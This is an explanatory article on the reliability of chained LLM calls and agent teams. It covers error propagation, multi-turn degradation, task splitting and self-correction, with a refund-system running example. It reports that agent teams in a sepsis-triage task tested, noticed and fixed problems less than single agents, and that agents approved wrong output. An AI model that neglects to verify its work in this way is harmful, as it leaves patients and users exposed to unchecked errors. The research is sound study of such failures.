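The researchers used three tasks based on medical records, such as identifying a patient's type of multiple sclerosis from clinical notes. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-20B, and ran three searches for each combination of model and task. Optimising for the combined score instead of accuracy alone lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations and lowered accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate fell from 21% to 13% and accuracy from 72% to 68%.

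The largest improvement in stability, which is also the most doubtful, came when Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a patient's chart supported an instruction. Its flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 53%. A model that always answered yes to this yes-or-no question would have a flip rate of zero. In three of the nine combinations, the search that ignored stability ended with a better combined score than the search that aimed for it, so the optimiser was not very good at maximising its target score. Each search used only 50 examples, and the study describes no separate test set, so the winner's curse may affect both measures.

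Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. Measuring the flip rate is useful for a hospital where several departments edit the same prompt. The shop has one prompt but many customers, so its developer could instead calculate the flip rate from reworded emails or repeated runs, though Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not try this.

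## Experiments that trace errors through a chain of calls

If the refund system pays £24 for a £42 kettle, the developer can't tell from the payment alone which of the four calls went wrong. To study how errors spread, researchers plant one at a known step. They let the first call finish, change a fact in its output, run the remaining calls, and look for the false fact in each later output. Because they know the right value, they can see whether a later call corrects the error, drops it, repeats it or builds on it. The method can't measure how often a model makes errors on its own, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

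### A false figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a chain of four calls that writes financial analyses. A "Researcher" copies figures from a company's filings, an "Analyst" calculates changes and ratios, a "Writer" turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a "Reviewer" checks that the report is consistent. Only the Researcher sees the filings, and each later call receives only the previous call's text.

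A program changed figures in the Researcher's output before the Analyst received it. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. This produced 346 false figures across 140 questions.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher outputs $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% over the previous year. The Writer reports that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chains. The Reviewer, which has no filings to check, approves the reasoning. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4%. Correcting only the dollar amount in the final report would leave the false rise and its false explanation in place.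 The 12.8% error in the cost figure is smaller than the experiment's rules allow, so the example is best read as an illustration.

The researchers looked for the planted errors in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor, read each output without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table shows the share of errors each method found.

| Output examined | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | At least one of them |
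|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper states that every error was detectable in the Researcher's output, but there were eight that neither method found there. The largest drop came at the first handover. A checker can compare $71.2 billion directly with a filing, but to check a rise of 8.3% it has to work out which two figures the percentage came from.

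Some of the drop probably occurred because later calls left figures out, and a checker can't find a figure that is missing from the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain again with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92.2% of the false figures still appeared in the Analyst's output, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. The count can also miss harm because it covers only the planted number, not a growth rate that the Analyst calculated from it.

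Better models found more of the errors in the Researcher's output, from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5 397B. All four models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts. Without the filings, a model can judge only whether a number is plausible, and many of the false dollar amounts were plausible. The shop has the same difficulty, since £24 is as plausible a price for a kettle as £42. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for these models, so some may have found more errors by flagging more figures.

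### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar describe how an error spreads through four states. It starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and is finally invisible. At each handover it has some chance of escaping detection, and their model multiplies these chances to predict how many errors survive.

To measure how often errors escape detection, the researchers put a check, called a gate, after each of the first three calls. The gate is a program that compares numbers with reference values and attaches a correction for the next call. The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. With the gates, 16.2% of the false figures reached the final report, compared with 60.7% with no check and 58.4% when the same program checked only the final report.

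Singh and Pawar's experiment supports checking early and passing on corrections. Their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one goes too far. The final check could report errors but not send the report back for correction, so it could hardly have reduced the number of errors.

Singh and Pawar also advise developers to prioritize the first gate, but their data make the second look more important than they suggest. The percentages reported for the gates are shares of all the planted errors, including those no longer in the text. With the gates running, the false figures appeared in the Researcher's output in 96.8% of cases, in the Analyst's in 70.2% and in the Writer's in 24.6%. Of the false figures still present, the first gate therefore caught roughly 78%, the second 74% and the third 43%. Errors were harder to catch in prose, but much less so than the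 escape rate of 89.3% suggests. The Analyst also often repeated figures that the first gate had flagged, and the second gate caught many of these. Singh and Pawar did not test the chain with only the first gate.

Multiplying the escape rates also underestimates survival, giving 10.6% against the measured 16.2%. The paper attributes this gap to reformatted numbers. Another reason is that the gates tended to miss the same errors. If they had worked independently, they would have caught about 89% of the errors between them, but they caught 77%, barely more than the first gate did alone.

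The gates made only one wrong correction in 266. But in 87 cases the next call removed the false value without putting in the right one, and the reports' average consistency score was 3.93 out of 5, against 4.44 with only the final check. A developer could avoid some of these gaps by having the program replace the number instead of the model. In the refund system, the first gate would compare the extracted price with the order database. This works for the price because the shop has a trusted record of it, but not for whether the kettle cracked before or after delivery, which the shop has no trusted record of.

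### Fresh and inherited errors

Researchers can also study the errors a model makes by itself, if they can separate new errors from those carried over from earlier steps. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) does this by testing each step twice. In one test, the model receives a correct history of the earlier steps, so any error is new. In the other, it continues from its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

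Their tasks are artificial. A tool takes a number and returns another, and the model has to choose the next tool according to whether the new number is odd or even. The share lost is 1 − g/p, where p is the accuracy with a correct history and g is the accuracy with the model's own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Steps in the task | Correct history | Own history | Share lost to earlier errors |
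|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 6 | 57% | 18% | 69% |
| 8 | 54% | 17% | 68% |

The model did somewhat worse as the history grew, even when everything in it was correct (the second column falls from 70% to 54%), but inherited errors lowered its performance much more.

Short chains understate this damage because an error in the last step can't affect any later step. If errors fall evenly across the steps, half of them are in the last step of a two-step chain, but only a sixth in a six-step chain. The larger Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors on four-step tasks, six of them in the last step, so inherited errors seemed to have almost no effect on it. On six-step tasks, it lost 19% of its accuracy to them. Noorain and colleagues had only about a dozen tasks of each length for this model, so the 19% is rough. Still, a developer who extends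 a two-call prototype to six calls can't assume that errors will spread as little as they did in the prototype.

The scoring method also affects the result. At first, Noorain and colleagues counted a step as correct only if it matched a fixed reference path. The tools' formulas were hidden from the model, so after one wrong call it could not work out the numbers on that path. None of the 869 steps that followed an error counted as correct, and a model that recovered well would have scored no better than one that never recovered.

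The researchers then scored the stored replies again, counting a step as correct if it applied the rule correctly to the number the model actually had. On this measure, an earlier error reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM 2 7B, with wide margins of error. Most of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from applying the rule correctly to a wrong number. The refund system would make this kind of error if its second call correctly applied the policy to a wrong price of £24. Stronger models may behave differently, but Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps, so the researchers couldn't measure how an error would affect its later steps.

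### Well-formed output with no support

Information can also get lost or garbled between calls even when no statement is false. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, gave the GLM-5.2 model evidence from 60 consumer complaints about financial companies. One call made a decision, a second audited it, and a third handled problems. Each case came in four versions, with the evidence intact, shortened, partly missing or contradictory. The table shows how many replies contained the required fields in a form software could read.

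| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Shortened | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Partly missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Contradictory | 79% | 88% | 63% |

Readable replies became more common when the evidence got worse, although the increases for partly missing evidence could be due to chance. Successful replies fell to zero in all three degraded versions. The audit call detected the degraded evidence in all 141 of its readable replies, but the escalation call recovered none of the 112 cases.

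The zeros are less alarming than they look, because Rahman counted a reply as successful only if it was readable and the model had judged the case valid. A model that correctly reported that the evidence was insufficient would have failed. The chain also had no step for fetching the missing evidence, so the last call could do little. Even with intact evidence, about half of the replies were unreadable.

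The experiment is better evidence about monitoring, because a developer who tracked only the share of readable replies would have concluded that the system was improving. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, similarly reports that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. One case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain whose later steps gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A refund decision could go wrong in the same way if the first call summarised the complaint as "item faulty" and left out that the customer had dropped the kettle.

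### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers often spread a request over several messages. They might ask for a refund, then name the kettle, then give the date, and only then mention that it arrived cracked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. Fifteen models received each instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, as a list of all the pieces in one prompt, and one piece per turn from a simulated user.

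On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received one piece of the instruction per turn than when they received the whole instruction at once. They kept 95% of their score when given all the pieces in one list, so splitting the instructions explains little of the drop. The models also had no fewer chances to answer in the turn-by-turn conversations, which continued until the model gave a right answer or the pieces ran out.

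Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Across repeated runs, a model's 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often answered too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones, so errors in their early replies carried over into later ones. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points between the two percentiles.

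Laban and Hayashi tested two remedies on four of the tasks. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one new prompt | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, while giving the model the same pieces in a new prompt avoided nearly all of it. The most likely reason is that the new prompt doesn't contain the model's earlier attempts. The shop's harness could therefore gather the customer's messages into a new prompt for each decision and leave out the model's previous replies. This is easier for the shop than for a person using a chatbot, because the harness already assembles every prompt.

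According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop in accuracy, compared with 39% for older models. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The simulated user revealed at most one piece of information per turn and never changed its mind, and Laban suspects that real users would cause larger losses.

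Training can help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the details before answering, which raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Customers of a closed model can't do this without the weights, but they could tell the model in the system prompt to ask for missing details before it answers. Laban and Hayashi deliberately left out such instructions to see how models behave by default, so their results don't show how much the instructions would help.

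### Why teams of agents check less

In a team of agents, several models divide a job and exchange messages or files. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of such teams and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 records from seven software frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in just over 200 records, 42% of failures were problems with the specification, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were poor checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists individual kinds of failure, including repeating finished steps, failing to ask for clarification, withholding information from another agent, and approving wrong output.

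These shares describe only the failures that occurred, so they don't show how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better. Some kinds of failure also depend on how a developer builds the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that lost conversation history and repeated steps don't arise as failures of the team when each agent keeps its own separate context.

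*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error through a team of agents as an epidemic. The error spreads at first if βρ > δ, where β is how readily agents adopt an error from one another, ρ measures how closely the team is connected, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error. The model's curves closely matched the observed spread in several team layouts, but the paper fitted them to those same observations, so the match is weak evidence that the model could predict how errors spread in a new team.

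Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed (quoted by Patel and colleagues). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all used the same Claude model. They ran this comparison with five models, about 30 times for each arrangement.

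In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

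With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a news recommender and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

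Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Each coder in a team worked on one of eight parts. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. In a statistical analysis of all five models on the sepsis task, the single agent's lead over the team fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

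That analysis doesn't prove cause and effect. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows how much each one raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, and how much of that gain the researchers attribute to more testing, noticing and fixing.

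| Change to the team | Gain | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (uncertain) | 74% |
| Written safety requirements | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file. The manager wrote the safety requirements before dividing up the work. These requirements didn't increase testing, but they seem to have made each coder more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the requirements was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news recommender. Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions mentioned safety.

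For the refund system, this suggests making one call responsible for the whole outcome and giving it the original email, the order record and the power to stop a payment. The experiment is only loosely comparable, because it used only Claude models and its coders worked for far longer than a single call does.

### When splitting a task helps

Splitting a job lets a developer test each step separately, but whether it also raises accuracy depends on the job.

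*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
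| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Terminal commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. The single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each in less depth.

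In crafting, each move depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three turns. The team of agents split the recipe and the inventory between separate members, although looking them up took almost no work, and used much of its budget on messages.

Splitting a task therefore helps most when its parts don't depend on each other and a single agent can't cover them all within its budget. The total budget was fixed, and teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns per task against 7.2 for a single agent, so each agent in the team had less room to reason. A business willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team than the table shows.

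Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is a rough guide at best. Results on crafting and software repair fit the rule. However, one kind of team improved results on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and teams with a coordinator did worse than a single agent on terminal commands, where the single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The statistical term behind the rule was also no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks.

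In the study, teams whose agents never communicated failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate of a single agent. The study also reports that these teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, but that figure measures extra work in the agents' logs, not the rate of failed tasks.

Another way to split a task is to let the model plan it and leave the steps to ordinary code. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) tested this on 300 data-processing tasks. In one call, the model chose steps from a fixed list and filled in their settings. A program then checked the plan, for example that each step could accept the previous step's output, and assembled the final program from prewritten code. On 50 tasks designed around confusing data layouts, the method solved 44, while GPT-4.1 solved 20 and Claude Sonnet 26 when they wrote the whole program themselves. Model use for all 300 tasks cost $0.36, compared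 with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude Sonnet.

Much of the gain probably came from using tested code, since the other models had to write everything from scratch and could not repair it. The method also works only if the developer can list the steps in advance, and Harikumar tested only sequences without branches. The checks confirm that each required setting is present but not that it is correct. In the refund system, a similar design would stop the model from inventing a payment step, but it would still pay £24 if the plan listed that price.

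## Experiments that ask a model to revise its work

The fourth call in the shop's refund system checks the draft reply and can send it back for revision. The revision may correct a wrong refund, but it may also introduce an error into a correct one. To see which happens more often, researchers compare a model's answers before and after revision. In unaided revision, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only the task, its earlier answer and an instruction to check that answer.

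In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, sometimes over several rounds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the method's average gain at 20% across tasks, with only modest gains in mathematics. Soon after Self-Refine appeared, Huang and colleagues cast doubt on the idea. They had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 school arithmetic problems, and its correct answers fell from 191 to 183. When the researchers let it revise only the answers they knew were wrong, the number correct rose to 195.

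The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found that no early study had shown models improving their answers to general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. It also found that revision worked well when the model received reliable feedback from an outside source.

### Corrections and corruptions

The fall from 191 to 183 correct answers means that GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it repaired, but Huang and colleagues did not report the two counts separately. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) works out the possible counts. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 repaired between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. The fall would be hard to attribute to chance if GPT-4 spoiled eight answers and repaired none, but it could plausibly be chance if GPT-4 spoiled 17 and repaired nine.

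Two rates describe what revision does. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The corruption rate, g, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If the initial accuracy is p, wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so corrections add (1 − p)c to the accuracy. Right answers make up p of the total, so corruptions subtract pg. Therefore

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg.

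This is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly for any set of answers on which the researcher has measured both rates. Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones:

| Initial accuracy | Gained from corrections | Lost to corruptions | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 points | 3.5 points | 75.5% |
| 85% | 4.5 points | 4.25 points | 85.25% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.75 points | 91.75% |

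A revision step that helps a mediocre system can harm a good one, because a good system has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Revision raises accuracy only if c/g is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and g is the share of right answers it corrupts. This threshold is 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a corruption rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every error. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) independently derives the same rule.

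GPT-4o's results with Self-Refine show how misleading the change in accuracy can be by itself. Wan and colleagues gave it two tasks, among others. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the other was putting words in alphabetical order. The two rates follow from the shares of repaired and spoiled answers that they report:

| Task | Initial accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Accuracy after revision |
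|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17% | 33% | 65% | 34% |
| Sorting words | 86% | 55% | 17% | 79% |

GPT-4o was better at revising its sorted lists than its Game of 24 answers on both measures, yet revision lowered its accuracy on sorting and doubled its accuracy on the Game of 24. Each test had at most 100 questions, so the rates are approximate.

The formula also applies to repeated revision if the rates stay constant. Each round changes an accuracy of p to c + (1 − c − g)p. With c at 30% and g at 5%, a system that starts at 70% goes to 75.5% and then 79.1%, while one that starts at 95% goes to 91.75% and then 89.6%. Both approach c/(c + g), or 85.7%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula of the same form, in which the distance from the limit shrinks by a constant factor each round. In practice the correction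 rate probably falls, because the errors that survive one revision tend to be the hard ones.

To use the rule, the shop would have to grade the same emails before and after the revision step. In 1,000 emails, a system that is 95% accurate would make about 50 errors. If revision corrected 30% of those, the estimated correction rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. The estimated corruption rate would be much more precise because it would be based on the other 950 emails.

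### When the rates change

Correction and corruption rates depend on the revision step, the tasks and the inputs, so a developer can't look them up for a model. Reitich showed this with 500 arithmetic problems and two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. One model first solved each problem alone, then solved it again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt.

| | Llama, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama's solutions |
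|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Most of Mistral's gain of about 51 points probably came from reading a better model's solutions. Llama working alone got 83.8%, and using both models produced only seven more right answers than that, so a developer with access to Llama would gain little from adding Mistral.

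Extra text can also damage work that was already good. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when given only instructions, and 100 when given the same instructions and a helper text written by Mistral. The experiment included no failing programs, so it doesn't show whether the helper text would have repaired some of those. Llama had failed 603 of the 960 tasks, and the helper text would have had to produce 72 more repairs among them than the instructions alone to make up for the extra damage.

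The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting, and the rates differed between levels. When Reitich used one overall pair of rates to predict Mistral's accuracy on new problems, the average error was 0.8 points for an equal mix of levels but 7.1 points when all the problems came from one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points. Ordinary school problems aren't labelled by level, so Reitich tried six features of the text, including its length, but these separated the rates only weakly. Rates that the shop measured in spring, when most emails concerned damaged goods, might therefore be wrong in December, when most concern late parcels.

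### Unaided revision across many models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which covers 29 open models. Unaided revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set that Huang and colleagues used, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about whether correlations support causal claims. In total, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, and helped or made no difference in the other 43.

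When a model revises its answers, the net change in accuracy can hide both corrections and new errors. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B had a net loss because it corrected 122 answers but made 159 correct ones wrong. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B had a net gain because it corrected 381 answers, but it made 44 of its 230 correct ones wrong.

Zhang also kept the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and changed only the revision instruction. A neutral version told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others urged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one lowered it least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more new errors than corrections.

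Zhang trained small classifiers to decide case by case whether to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the selective method raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the selective method left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that the training and test examples were always separate. A customer who receives only text would also lack some of the confidence features.

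The arithmetic gains need particular caution. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but 17.4% is suspiciously low for school problems. Zhang checked individual records for only two combinations of model and task. In one, a limit on reply length cut off the model's reasoning on about half of the first attempts. A second attempt can then raise the score just by giving the model another chance to state its answer.

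Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show how large this effect can be. They tested mostly small open models and split the score changes into two groups: those on questions where the scoring program could read both the original and the revised answer, and those where it could read only one. The biggest apparent gain among the small and medium-sized models was 14.5 points, for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on MMLU, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions with two readable answers.

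In the other cases, revision may have changed the model's answer as well as making it clearer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the model had already written and forced it to finish with a permitted answer letter. The 14.5-point gain shrank to 5.3 points. Over the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain on readable answers. Readability therefore explains most of the effect, though some real improvement may remain.

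Unreadable answers can also produce false losses. Revision seemed to lower a 4-billion-parameter model's arithmetic score by 6.8 points when the prompts often led to cut-off replies, but raised it by 1.0 point when the prompts were clearer and the model had more room to answer. In another test, Chen and colleagues appended "Therefore, my final answer is" to the same model's unreadable arithmetic replies. The model then answered correctly 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% after a full revision. If a reply lacks a readable decision, the shop should first ask for the missing field without asking the model to reconsider its decision.

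The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed readable answers for the worse. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made real gains of between one and five points on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Chen and colleagues did not examine Zhang's data, so readability is only a plausible explanation for the large gains in that data.

### Closed models

Recent results for closed models are more favourable to revision than Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, two Gemini Pro models and two open models on tasks where they expected revision to help. In the logic task, known as SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. The researchers also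 used difficult reasoning puzzles from the BBEH benchmark and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

The table gives the correction rate followed by the corruption rate, both calculated from the reported shares. The Gemini Pro column refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except for the expert questions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
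|---|---|---|---|
| Logic conditions | 74% / 0% | 58% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| Puzzles with open answers | 14% / 24% | 24% / 25% | 9% / 0.5% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles | 20% / 38% | 27% / 23% | 25% / 3% |
| Expert questions | 12% / 77% | 19% / 52% | 16% / 27% |

Accuracy rose in 11 of these 12 cases, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. The clearest gain was on the logic task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the expert questions, the same model changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. It had so few right answers to begin with that correcting a small share of its wrong answers more than made up for the losses. Many of the right answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.

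Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to check the answers to each kind of puzzle. Revision helped more on the kinds whose answers were rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). In the refund system, a model can easily check whether the purchase date falls within the 30-day limit. It has no comparable way to check whether the kettle cracked before delivery, so asking it to reconsider that judgment is more likely to produce a different guess.

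A model asked to revise its work may make needless changes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the word game Codenames. One player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When told to reconsider, the model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A developer can watch for this by counting how often the revision step changes anything.

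Revision takes one or two extra calls, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether using those calls to generate independent answers and vote among them would have worked as well. Their results show that more computation helped, but not that self-criticism was the best use of it.

Older reasoning models gained less from the methods that Wan and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o3-mini started at 86.7% on the Game of 24, and Self-Refine corrected exactly as many wrong answers as it introduced. On checkmate-in-one chess positions, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 20.0%. A method that criticises answers with a checklist of yes/no questions reduced o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 to zero. Such a complete drop suggests the replies stopped matching the format the scorer expected.

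Wan and colleagues propose a different kind of second attempt. The model writes a general description of the problem, including its variables and rules, and then solves the problem again with this description in the prompt. Averaged over five tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 51% and o3-mini's from 73% to 78%. The method's inventors measured these figures themselves on small test sets, one of which had 30 problems.

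A model that notices an error may still fail to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that on MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice test, models revised wrong answers between three and 21 times as often as right ones. Their accuracy hardly changed, so most revisions must have replaced one wrong option with another. In a further test that used the known answers to guide revisions, three results showed correction rates of 17%, 17% and 37%. Choosing at random among the remaining options would have succeeded 33% of the time.

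*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because the errors they still make are deeper, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. DeepSeek's model corrected 17% of its wrong arithmetic answers (5 of 30), against 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. The explanation is plausible, but with only 30 errors from DeepSeek, the difference could be due to chance. Li also concludes that hints about an error's location made every model worse, although DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The experiment used only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often models change correct answers to wrong ones.

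### Revision with outside evidence

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. If the harness asks for a revision only when a test fails, code that passes stays as it is. Outside evidence such as a test result can therefore keep the model from changing right answers, even if it doesn't make the model better at fixing errors.

Chen and colleagues give a version of the accuracy formula for selective revision. Suppose a check flags a share t of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, and the model revises only those. Then

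change in accuracy = (1 − p)tc − pfg,

where c and g now apply to the flagged answers. Take the system with 95% accuracy that lost 3.25 points when it revised everything. If a check flags 80% of its errors and 5% of its right answers, and the rates remain 30% and 5%, accuracy rises to about 96%. But a model that hears its right answer has failed a check may be more inclined to change it. If it corrupted half of the right answers that the check flagged by mistake, accuracy would fall to 93.8%. The shop should therefore measure its check's false alarms as carefully as the errors it catches.

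Huang and colleagues' revision with known answers is the ideal case, because checking against those answers never flags a right answer as wrong. All four extra right answers therefore came from correcting wrong ones. The shop can run a similar check only on facts it holds elsewhere, as Singh and Pawar's program did with the figures in financial reports.

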